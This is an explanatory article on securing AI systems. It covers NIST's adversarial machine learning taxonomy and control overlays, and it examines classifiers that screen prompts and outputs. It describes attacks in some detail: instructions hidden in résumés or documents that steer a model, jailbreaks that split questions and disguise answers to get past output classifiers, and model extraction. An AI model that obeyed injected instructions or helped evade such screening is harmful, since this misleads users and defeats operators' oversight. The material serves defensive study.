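# Securing the outputs and interactions of generative and predictive AI

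## What AI systems put out and what can go wrong

An AI system takes in data and returns an output, such as a number, label, paragraph or picture, which people or other programs then act on. Securing outputs and interactions means controlling what the system returns, who sees it, who can tamper with it and what actions it triggers. Part of this work is ordinary computer security, such as protecting passwords and networks and managing access rights. The rest belongs to adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks that exploit the statistical way models learn from data.

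The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes security guidance for government and industry, groups AI systems by their output. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes predictive systems as analysing historical data to forecast outcomes, trends or behaviour, as in résumé review and credit underwriting. Generative systems create new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on both kinds, predictive systems still dominate industrial use, but adoption of generative systems is rising.

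Four systems illustrate the differences. Two come from an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued in January as part of a project to adapt its existing security controls to AI. In one, a plant feeds sensor readings to a model that predicts machine failures, and software opens maintenance work orders from the predictions. In the other, a model scans job applicants' résumés, predicts who would succeed and does the initial screening. Unlike the sensor readings, which belong to the plant, the résumés come from strangers who each have a reason to want a high score.

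The third system is a company assistant. When an employee asks a question, for example about parental leave, a search step fetches internal documents and a language model uses them to answer. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar system, a chatbot for human-resources questions. The fourth system is an image generator that anyone can prompt, and its pictures may spread far beyond the person who requested them.

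### How a score and a paragraph come about

Developers usually build a predictive model from past cases whose answers they know. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to shrink a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers fall from the recorded ones. If the answer is one of a few classes, the task is classification; if it is a quantity, the task is regression. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each input x by a learned weight w, adds a constant b and squeezes the sum into a probability:

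p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

For a pump, the inputs might be vibration, temperature and hours since the last service, and p is the estimated chance of failure. The plant picks a threshold, perhaps 0.7, and the software opens a work order for any pump above it. Most predictive models are discriminative like this one, meaning they learn only the boundary between classes, not how to generate realistic data about a pump or an applicant.

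A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this many times to produce a chatbot's answer. The same prompt can produce different answers because the program usually picks at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be picked. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise that developers have added to training pictures. They make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps.

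Developers of generative models then train them further on example answers written by people and on human ratings of the models' own answers, to curb outputs the developers do not want. Attackers who want the curbed behaviour back later target these restraints.

Generative and predictive AI overlap. Vassilev and colleagues point out that generative models can also do predictive work, such as judging the sentiment of a text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier as very similar to a language model, except that its output comes from a much smaller set. It treats an agent as the case where the output is code that runs in some environment. Security therefore depends heavily on how large the set of possible outputs is and what happens to the output afterwards. For example, a firm that has a language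 model read résumés, and accepts only "advance" or "reject" from it, has built a predictive system on a generative model. Although the system has as few possible outputs as a classifier, an applicant can still write instructions to the model into the résumé, which would be pointless against logistic regression.

### What an interaction contains

The pump model takes in a row of readings and returns a score. The company assistant takes in far more. Liao and colleagues distinguish four ways of using a generative system: directly as a general-purpose model, as a model fine-tuned for a special task, through an application built around the model, or through an agent that can use outside tools. Each successive way adds material to the exchange.

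By the time the assistant answers the question about parental leave, its input may hold

- the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions;
- the employee's question and the earlier turns of the conversation;
- passages from internal documents, which a search step has selected and pasted in (the technique goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation);
- the results of tool calls, in which a program treats part of the model's output as a request to run some function, runs it and feeds the result back.

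The operator may also keep logs of all this, and a log of questions to a human-resources chatbot can be as sensitive as the personnel files.

Everything on that list reaches the model as text in one stream. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A sentence in a retrieved document can similarly work as a command, although the employee never wrote it and may never see it.

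Predictive systems also have a feedback loop, though a slower one. In both of NIST's use cases, the organisation updates the model with records of which machines needed repair or which interviews and hires went well. The model's outputs therefore help shape its next version, and anyone who can influence the recorded outcomes can influence that version too. This has happened to deployed systems that kept learning from material supplied by outsiders. In the incidents that Vassilev and colleagues collect, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted doctored ransomware samples to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify that family.

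### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has long grouped its aims under three properties, which also apply to AI. Confidentiality means information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means nobody has altered or steered the outputs without authorisation. Availability means authorised users get timely and usable service.

Vassilev and colleagues write "privacy" where general security texts write "confidentiality", and they use it for secrets about people in the training data as well as secrets about the model itself, such as its parameters. Villa and colleagues separate the privacy of training data from the privacy of what users type during an interaction. That distinction matters for the company assistant because its documents and conversations are likely to be more sensitive than anything in the model's original training data.

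The table gives one failure for each property and each kind of model, using attack types from the index that opens the NIST taxonomy.

| | Predictive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | An outsider queries the applicant model and works out that a particular person's record was in its training data (membership inference). | A user prompts the image generator until it returns a photograph from its training set (training-data extraction). |
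| Integrity | An applicant alters a résumé so that the model scores a weak candidate as strong (evasion). | A document in the company's store contains hidden instructions, and the assistant gives employees a false summary (prompt injection). |
| Availability | Someone corrupts the sensor records that feed retraining, and the failure model becomes too inaccurate to use (data poisoning). | Hidden instructions forbid the assistant to use its search function, and it stops finding documents (prompt injection). |

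The index gives every attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, and NIST's January outline uses these identifiers to link controls to attacks. The last column below shows where the index places each attack except the jailbreak, which has no entry of its own. The taxonomy describes jailbreaks in its chapter on generative systems and in its glossary.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Kind of model |
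|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Inserts or alters training data | Both |
| Clean-label poisoning | Plants training examples without control over their labels | Predictive |
| Targeted poisoning | Poisons training so that outputs change for a few chosen cases | Both |
| Backdoor poisoning | Poisons training so that a trigger in the input sets off a chosen output | Both |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model's parameters, or supplies a tampered model | Both |
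| Evasion | Changes an input so that the model gives the wrong output | Predictive |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that drive up computing time and energy use | Predictive |
| Membership inference | Works out from outputs whether a given record was in the training data | Both |
| Reconstruction | Recovers the contents of training records from a trained model or from aggregate figures | Predictive |
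| Property inference | Learns a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of people with a sensitive attribute | Predictive |
| Model extraction | Rebuilds a model, or a close copy, from its answers | Predictive |
| Training-data extraction | Recovers training records or passages from outputs | Generative |
| Prompt extraction | Gets a model to reveal the operator's hidden instructions | Generative |
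| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that the model takes in | Generative |
| Leaking from user interactions | Uses hidden instructions to coax information out of the user | Generative |
| Compromising connected resources | Uses injected instructions to take data from mailboxes or files that the system can open | Generative |
| Jailbreak | Writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its safeguards forbid | Generative |

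Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly than the table does, to include a user's own attempts to override the operator's instructions. They call the hidden variety "indirect" prompt injection. Their index lists model extraction only under predictive systems, but their text also describes it for language models, where researchers have recovered one layer of a commercial model through ordinary queries. Since June 2025, the publication record has carried a notice of an error on the first page of the index, to be corrected in a later revision.

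### Misuse, a goal that only generative systems have

For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a fourth attacker goal to the three violations, called misuse, in which the attacker wants to get around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its outputs. Suppose a user of the image generator finds a wording that produces a picture the provider's rules forbid. The harm falls on somebody else, perhaps the person in the picture, even though no secret has leaked, the service ran on time, and the user got exactly what they asked for.

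It is useful to treat misuse separately from integrity attacks, although it could be classed as one because the provider meant the system to refuse. In most integrity attacks on a generative system, the user is a victim whom the operator wants to protect, whereas in misuse the user is the adversary, so the operator has to defend against the same people it serves. The applicant model can be wrong or unfair about a person, but it can't be misused in this way, because its outputs, "advance" and "reject", are both permitted and neither is dangerous in itself.

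### Attack and ordinary error

Models also go wrong without being attacked. The pump model might miss a failure because the sensor was dirty, or the assistant might misstate the leave policy because the search step fetched last year's version. Vassilev and colleagues leave such inaccuracy out of their taxonomy, which covers only deliberate interference. Villa and colleagues distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm from the model's own inabilities, from security, which concerns malicious actors. They still apply confidentiality, integrity and availability to both, so they count an incorrect answer as an integrity problem whether or not anyone deliberately caused it.

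A deployer has to control both, whatever they are called. A missed failure stops the production line whether an attack or a dirty sensor caused the miss. NIST's January outline takes its attacks from the taxonomy but also covers problems that don't involve an attacker. It warns that small configuration changes could introduce bias or drift, and that uncontrolled model updates could amount to a self-inflicted denial of service.

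Evidence that a system handles error well is poor evidence that it resists attack. Accuracy on a test set is an average over more or less random cases, while an attacker looks for the worst case. A screening model that is right about 99 résumés in 100 will rarely misjudge an honest applicant, but a dishonest one can keep rewording a résumé until the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques fool classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries and no knowledge of how the model works inside.

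It can be hard to tell an attack from an accident after the fact. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 that attackers had doctored crudely, by cropping, masking and blurring, without the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. A blurred image could just as easily have been an accident. The identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, by people using masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. A team preparing only for exotic attacks would not have been looking for what happened in either case.

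### How much one answer can hold

Generative outputs can carry far more information than predictive ones, so the two need to be secured differently in several ways. An answer chosen from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits. A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a score rounded to a whole percentage, which has 101 possible values, carries at most 6.7 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to about 16.6 bits, so an answer of 1,000 tokens can carry about 16,600.

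These are upper limits, and ordinary prose falls far below them because grammar and meaning make most words fairly predictable. But an attacker who steers the output can have the model print a list of account numbers or an encoded file instead.

A secret nine-digit identity number has a billion possible values, which amounts to just under 30 bits. An attacker who gets only yes/no answers needs at least 30 of them to be sure of the number, even if each question is perfectly chosen. Generated text could in theory convey the number in two tokens, and in practice it takes a handful. It therefore makes sense for the owner of a predictive model to count and limit queries, whereas a single answer from a company's AI assistant may reveal the whole number.

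A small output protects less than this arithmetic suggests, because sometimes the secret is itself only one bit long. If a model was trained on data from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in that data reveals their diagnosis. Many predictive services also return a confidence score with the label. Membership inference, the attack that determines whether a record was in the training data, usually uses these scores, although researchers have built versions that need only the label.

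A line of code can confirm that the applicant model returned only "advance" or "reject", but this reveals little, because an "advance" obtained by trickery is identical to an honest one. The checker has to use other evidence, such as the résumé, a second model's score or how the hire turned out. Generated text is harder to check against a list of acceptable outputs, since a 1,000-token answer drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible forms. A person, rule or second model has to assess each answer and may misjudge it. The text does contain evidence, though, and a filter can compare it with the system prompt or search it for customer numbers, then block what matches. Such comparisons catch literal copies more easily than paraphrases, and Vassilev and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown them to be a rigorous defence against prompt theft.

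Defenders can also use the spare room in an output. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, can hold at most about 25 million bits. A provider can imperceptibly alter some of them to record that a machine made the picture, but a yes/no answer has no room for such a mark.

### Where a control can sit

A control is any technical or organisational measure that lowers a security risk. Between the arrival of data and the act that follows there are five places for one, with a path that leads back to the start:

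```
input  →  model  →  output  →  connected systems  →  human decision
  ↑                                                        |
  └──── retraining, conversation history, logs ←───────────┘
```

At the plant, the software could reject sensor readings that are physically impossible (input). Developers could train the model so that small changes in a reading do not flip its prediction (model). A rule could hold back any forecast outside an agreed range (output). The account that opens work orders could have no permission to shut down the line (connected systems), and an engineer could approve expensive repairs (human decision).

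The company assistant can have controls at the same points, though the controls themselves differ. The operator could strip instructions from retrieved documents, train the model to rank the operator's instructions above anything it retrieves, scan the draft answer for restricted material, block the assistant from sending email outside the firm, and ask the employee to confirm before anything leaves. The order matters because an early control is applied before anyone knows what the model will do with an input, while a late one can be applied to the result but leaves less time and fewer chances to catch a problem. Controls can also fail together. Vassilev and colleagues warn that when one language model screens another, a prompt that gets past the first may also get past the second.

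Six approaches focus on different parts of this chain. NIST favours adapting existing security controls to AI at every point in it. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), the NIST project's page under its new name, gives the aim as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. Companies that offer generative models to the public tend to favour screening, in which a separate classifier checks prompts and outputs and can block them. Security engineers who expect the model to be fooled eventually prefer to limit what an untrusted output can reach, through narrow permissions and well-defined interfaces. Privacy researchers and statistical agencies favour limiting what each answer reveals. The US Census Bureau did this for its 2020 results with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a system's output. Researchers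 in robustness and formal verification, a method long used in avionics, want forecasts and scores to stay within tested or proved limits. Marking generated content appeals most to providers and platforms that care about what happens after a picture or text leaves the system, when the only person able to check it may be a stranger.

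## Adapting existing security controls to AI

NIST starts from the fact that most of an AI system is ordinary software. A trained model is a file of numbers on a server. A program loads the file, people and other programs log in to query the model, and a network carries the answers. In the concept paper that launched its control overlays project, quoted by ClearanceJobs, NIST calls modern AI systems "predominantly software" but says their risks differ from those of traditional software. In a presentation of the project, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) expect the necessary controls to be largely the same as for other software.

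One argument for this view is that attackers take the easiest route. A thief who can copy the applicant model from a badly protected server has no reason to rebuild it through thousands of queries. Someone with access to the hiring records can corrupt the next version of the model without knowing any machine learning. Reusing existing controls is also practical, because large organisations already employ people to choose, install and audit them, and NIST has published procedures for assessing them. Pillitteri and Vassilev complain that AI security guidelines are often very high-level and call for ones that people can assess consistently, so it makes sense to borrow controls that auditors already know how to check.

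Some existing security controls work for AI unchanged. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) includes one for detecting unauthorised changes to software and data. An organisation can compute a cryptographic hash of the approved model file, a short string that changes if even one bit of the file does, and compute it again whenever the system starts. If the two strings differ, the file has changed since approval. The check works as well for a language model with billions of parameters as for a pump model with ten, because nobody has to understand what the parameters do. However, it can't detect that a model learned from corrupted data before it was approved, because the hash will still match.

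### How an overlay is made

Each control in SP 800-53 has a code. AC-6, for example, is the sixth control in the access-control family, and SC-7(10) is the tenth enhancement of SC-7, which covers system boundaries. Each entry contains a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in (such as how often to run a test), and a discussion that explains it. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to one kind of system.

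NIST set out the procedure in its January outline. Its staff first map the attacks in the taxonomy to controls that could counter them. They then identify the controls an organisation should already have, assuming it uses NIST's "moderate" baseline, the set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Finally, they tailor the controls to a use case by changing their requirements, filling in their blanks or adding to their discussion sections.

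Pillitteri and Vassilev's illustrative, non-exhaustive mapping lists 11 controls for model poisoning, including least privilege, configuration management, malicious-code protection, integrity checks and supply-chain controls. An organisation then compares the list with the controls it already runs and looks for gaps, because a control that applies organisation-wide on paper may not cover every component. For example, a firm might scan every email attachment for malware but not the model files its data scientists download.

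NIST's January outline contains example text for 11 controls and proposes 48 more. Five of the 11 already belong to the moderate baseline. NIST added explanation to all 11 but did not change any of their requirements. It also filled in a blank in the vulnerability scanning control, specifying that an organisation should scan again after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline. This is fairly good evidence that the existing catalogue fits AI, although the wording may be general enough to fit almost anything. NIST also chose these controls to illustrate the format and may still reword others.

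### Four controls at the plant

The pump model is a good test of how much these controls achieve. NIST has written AI-specific text for the first two controls below but has only listed the other two as candidates, so how to use those two at the plant has to be worked out from the general catalogue.

Least privilege (AC-6) means giving each person and program only the access that its task needs. NIST suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the prediction service and the program that monitors the model, each with access to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. At the plant, the prediction service could read sensor data and write forecasts, but not access the repair records. The retraining program could read those records and produce a new model, but not deploy it. An intruder who took over one account would gain only that account's access. Least privilege would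 not stop a technician who is entitled to record repairs from recording false ones.

Exfiltration prevention (SC-7(10)) means stopping information from leaving the system and regularly testing whether it can. The usual techniques include disconnecting unneeded network interfaces and watching for traffic of an unexpected type or volume, which might catch someone copying the model file. NIST's text for predictive AI adds the harder aim of keeping information about the model and its training data from leaking through ordinary use. In model extraction, every outgoing message is a legitimate forecast, so defenders have to watch the pattern of queries instead. Suppose a plant has 400 pumps and scores each one hourly, making 9,600 forecasts a day. It would notice an account that requested 100,000 forecasts in a day, but not one that requested an extra 200. NIST's text gives no threshold, and the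 right one depends on how many queries an attacker would need to extract that model.

Output filtering (SI-15) checks that a program's output is consistent with the expected content, blocks extraneous material, and alerts the monitoring tools. The catalogue gives the example of SQL injection, which can make a database return results that the application would not normally produce. For the pump model, the filter could require a number between 0 and 1, a pump that exists, and a current timestamp. This would keep malformed output away from the work-order software, but the filter would still let through a false 0.2 for a pump that is about to fail.

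Fail-safe procedures (SI-17) list possible failures with instructions for each. If the sensors stop reporting, or the filter rejects several forecasts in a row, the plant could suspend automatic work orders, alert the shift engineer and go back to servicing pumps at fixed intervals. The control suits the plant well because fixed-interval servicing is a tolerable fallback. The applicant screener has no such default because advancing everyone and rejecting everyone are both bad, so a recruiter would have to read every application. In both cases somebody has to notice the failure first, and a model's outputs may be wrong without any obvious sign.

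### Where the project stands

NIST (2025) released the concept paper on 14 August 2025, with proposed use cases for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents and AI developers. At that stage NIST hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to the third quarter of that fiscal year, April to June 2026, and split the work into a series:

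- IR 8605, an overview of the method
- IR 8605A, on predictive AI
- IR 8605B, on generative AI
- IR 8605C, for AI developers
- IR 8605D, on agents

NIST wanted to publish the first two as drafts by that date, the others through 2026 and 2027, and final versions in 2027 if resources allowed.

When NIST updated the project's page on 20 October 2026, the page still listed no public draft. The update announced a new project name, which replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use that term. The use cases did not change. The overlays will be voluntary, and organisations wanting to apply them at that point had worked text for 11 controls on predictive AI but only a description of the use case for generative AI.

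NIST is also drafting a broader document, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (IR 8596, 2025), which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile lists outcomes to aim for, whereas an overlay lists controls to install. Unlike the overlays, it covers language models and predictive analytics in a single document. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* says the December 2025 draft gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for each of three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile is not binding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* argues that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat it as a benchmark for whether a firm took reasonable care.

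Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems whose intended use makes them "high-risk", such as software for filtering job applications, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. This duty is the same whether a firm builds its applicant screener as a scoring formula or on a language model. The article covers data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, but it leaves providers to choose their controls. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 lists baseline security requirements for each phase of an AI system's life, from design to disposal.

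### Controls without a proven mechanism

The main objection to NIST's approach is that a catalogue entry sets a goal but doesn't supply a working way to reach it. Ordinary software usually has one, such as hashes to detect altered files or encryption to protect stored ones, but AI models often don't. In slides for an earlier talk, Vassilev, who also co-wrote the taxonomy and the overlay presentation, stated that AI algorithms have no information-theoretic security guarantees and that researchers have proved impossibility results that make security "intractable". In Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), he also notes theoretical limits on the strength of current mitigations. NIST itself has warned of significant limitations in the available defences and asked researchers for better ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant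 Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*.

The lack of information-theoretic guarantees is less serious than it sounds, because most everyday encryption lacks them too. Such guarantees hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, whereas most everyday encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody has learned to solve quickly. The impossibility results are more serious, although a proof that no defence can stop every attack doesn't determine how well a defence can work in a single, narrow system. Differential privacy is an exception, as it has both an entry in the catalogue (SI-19(6)) and a mathematical guarantee, though it reduces accuracy.

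Input validation (SI-10) works for sensor readings but not for language models. The catalogue describes a field that accepts only values from 1 to 100 and therefore rejects "387" and "abc". It also says that software must encode text from outsiders properly, so that no other component mistakes it for a command. But a language model has no list of valid sentences, and it reads data and instructions in one stream. NIST's outline suggests parsing inputs for system commands, as software does to detect SQL injection, but almost any English sentence can be a command to a language model. An auditor could therefore confirm that a firm validates its inputs and learn very little about whether the validation works.

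NIST's catalogue of controls was not designed to depend on every control working. Under the entry on short-lived system components (SI-14), organisations assume that some attacks by sophisticated adversaries will eventually succeed. Least privilege limits what an intruder can do even if nobody recognises the attack. NIST's text on quality metrics also partly addresses how to measure whether defences work. An organisation sets its own standards, which can include resilience against known types of attack, and does not deploy a model that fails to meet them.

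This reply is convincing for controls on files, accounts and connections. It is weaker for controls that have to judge what a text means or whether a forecast is right, because testing them against known attacks gives limited assurance about new ones. The overlays could help by identifying which controls belong to each group. NIST's proposed template has fields for the life-cycle phase, the assumptions, the tailoring and the relevant attacks, but none for how well the control works against those attacks.

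NIST's workshop report IR 8621 similarly warns that incident response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when people apply them to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One reason is that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. NIST still plans to update its existing guide, SP 800-61, rather than write a new one. It is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

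### One set of controls or two

NIST plans a separate set of controls for each type of AI, and organisations that use several types can combine them. The risks overlap considerably, however. Pillitteri and Vassilev list 13 risks for a company that uses a generative model internally. Going by NIST's index of attacks, five of these also apply to predictive models: data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, model poisoning and membership inference. Most of the others involve prompts, generated text or the systems connected to the model.

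The applicant screener can be used to compare the two kinds of model on the same task. Suppose a firm first builds it as a conventional scoring model. A program extracts years of experience, qualifications and certain skills from each résumé, and a logistic regression trained on the firm's past hires turns them into a score. The firm later replaces this with a general-purpose language model, which reads the whole résumé and the job description and answers "advance" or "reject". The firm does not train the new model further.

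| Risk | Scoring model | Language model as supplied |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant rewords a résumé to get a better result | Yes | Yes |
| An applicant hides instructions in a résumé | No | Yes |
| Someone falsifies the hiring records that the model learns from | Yes | No, unless the firm fine-tunes the model or puts past cases in the prompt |
| An outsider works out that someone's record was in the firm's training data | Yes | No, unless the firm fine-tunes the model |
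| The supplier's training data or model file is corrupt | Little, if the firm trains the model itself | Yes |
| The same résumé gets different answers | Only after the firm changes the model | Yes, through random sampling or a supplier's update |
| An intruder steals stored résumés | Yes | Yes, possibly from the supplier too |

The switch removes some risks and adds others. Past applicants gain some privacy because the new model wasn't trained on the firm's records. They could lose it if a recruiter pasted 20 old résumés into the prompt as examples, since that would send the applicants' details to whoever hosts the model.

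The new risk of hidden instructions is harder to address. Restricting the model to two possible answers stops it from leaking documents or sending emails, but a dishonest applicant could still hide an instruction in a résumé to make the model answer "advance". The scoring model avoids this problem because its program reads only certain fields. The firm could regain some of this protection by having the language model extract the same fields and using the old formula to make the decision. A hidden instruction could still falsify a field, but a recruiter could check the field against the résumé.

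This résumé-review system does not fit neatly into NIST's series. NIST classes résumé review as predictive, so a firm that chose its overlay by purpose would pick IR 8605A. The attacks that NIST lists for its 11 worked controls do not include prompt injection. A firm that chose by type of model would pick IR 8605B. Pillitteri and Vassilev describe that volume's use case as internal staff summarising and analysing documents. In that setting, the people whose text reaches the model are mostly not competing for a favourable answer. The firm needs controls from both volumes and would do better to choose them according to who writes the model's input and whose records the model was trained on.

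Forecasting models support this way of choosing controls. Some general-purpose ones turn a series of numbers into tokens and predict the next token, much as a language model continues a text. If the plant replaced its logistic regression with one of these, the inputs would still be sensor readings, so an attacker would have nowhere to write an instruction, and the range check on inputs would still work. Like the firm with the language model, the plant would depend on a supplier's training data and model file. It would therefore need the catalogue's control on provenance (SR-4), but very little from an overlay written for chatbots.

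## Screening prompts and outputs with classifiers

A line of code can check that a pump forecast lies between 0 and 1, but not whether a paragraph would help someone make a chemical weapon. Companies that offer language models to the public therefore use a separate classifier to make that judgement. Makers of open models, which anyone can download, publish similar classifiers, called guard models.

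A screening classifier returns only a label or a score, so it is itself a predictive model. Developers can measure its errors as they would the applicant screener's, and attackers can try to evade it much as they would evade that screener.

Developers also train the generative model to refuse requests, but that model then has to be as helpful as possible while still recognising every request it should refuse. A classifier only has to detect what should be blocked, and developers can retrain it when a new attack appears without changing the main model. An attacker also needs a single prompt that gets past both the classifier and the main model.

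Screening the answer also helps because the classifier doesn't need to recognise the trick that produced it. People can word a forbidden request in endless ways, but the answer is useful to them only if it contains the dangerous information. An attacker can ask the model to disguise its answer, but this makes the model's task harder. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack that broke up the question and disguised the answer, and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worries the researchers because it suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces the model's accuracy even less.

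### From a written policy to a stopped answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which is aimed narrowly at universal jailbreaks. These are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions about, in this case, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers reason that a non-expert who wants to make such a weapon needs detailed and correct answers to a long series of questions, and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. On this reasoning, a jailbreak that works only occasionally is little help, and the defence can succeed without catching every harmful answer.

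The developers start with a written policy, which they call a constitution, that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential for avoiding needless refusals. Without it, a classifier could easily learn to treat any mention of chemistry as harmful.

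The developers then use the policy to generate training examples. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes requests in each category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The developers expand the set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and they have a model invent further attacks. They also add a large pool of harmless material collected from contractors instead of from customers' conversations. If the policy changes, they can repeat the process with the new text.

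Two classifiers learn from these examples. The input classifier is a language model that processes the whole prompt and outputs its classification as the next token. It also learns to block attempts to set up a secret code with the main model, because a coded answer could get past a classifier that has no access to the prompt.

The output classifier has a harder job because users expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Its training minimises

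loss = λ · L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where pₜ is the estimate after t tokens and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps the classifier from losing its general command of language during training, and λ sets how much weight it has.

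When the estimate rises above a threshold, the software stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds for several of their classifiers by running them on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and allowing them to refuse 0.1% of it.

The surrounding software matters as much as the classifier. During Anthropic's first large test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, enough for a paragraph, after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

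### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of the 5,945 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

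share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When the harm is rarer, a larger share of the classifier's flags are wrong. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably even rarer on a service with millions of ordinary users.

The service's response to a flag should depend on this share. Closing an account after one flag would punish an innocent customer about five times out of six in the first example. Blocking a single answer does less damage, but it would still block a legitimate request from each of 4,995 customers, which is a failure of availability. The service could instead escalate each flagged request to a slower and more accurate classifier, or to a person.

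Many services therefore screen in two stages. Suppose a classifier that uses little compute checks all million requests and flags 99% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. It sends those 990 harmful and 49,950 harmless requests to a second classifier, which uses more compute and blocks 96% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The system still catches about 950 harmful requests but blocks only about 500 harmless ones.

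| System | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Two classifiers that make different mistakes | about 950 | about 500 | 66% |
| Two classifiers that make the same mistakes | about 950 | 4,995 | 16% |

The last row shows how the improvement can disappear. The harmless requests that reach the second classifier are the ones that look suspicious, such as a toxicologist's question about a poison. If the second classifier flags the same 4,995 requests as the single classifier did, it corrects no errors. The service still saves computing, because the second classifier, which uses more of it per request, reads only about 5% of the traffic.

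### Reading the exchange and the model's own activations

Anthropic's 2026 system uses two stages and closes a gap in the first version. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a forbidden question past the input classifier by scattering it through a long prompt in harmless-looking pieces. Attackers could also have the model replace telltale words with innocent ones, which the output classifier could not interpret because it had no access to the prompt. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which processes the prompt first and then checks the answer in small batches as the model generates it, using the prompt as context.

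Using a capable classifier to read everything in context takes a lot of compute, so the final system starts with a much simpler classifier, a linear probe. To produce each token, a language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe is a logistic regression like the plant's pump model, but its inputs are activations instead of vibration and temperature.

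The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for a mid-sized open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

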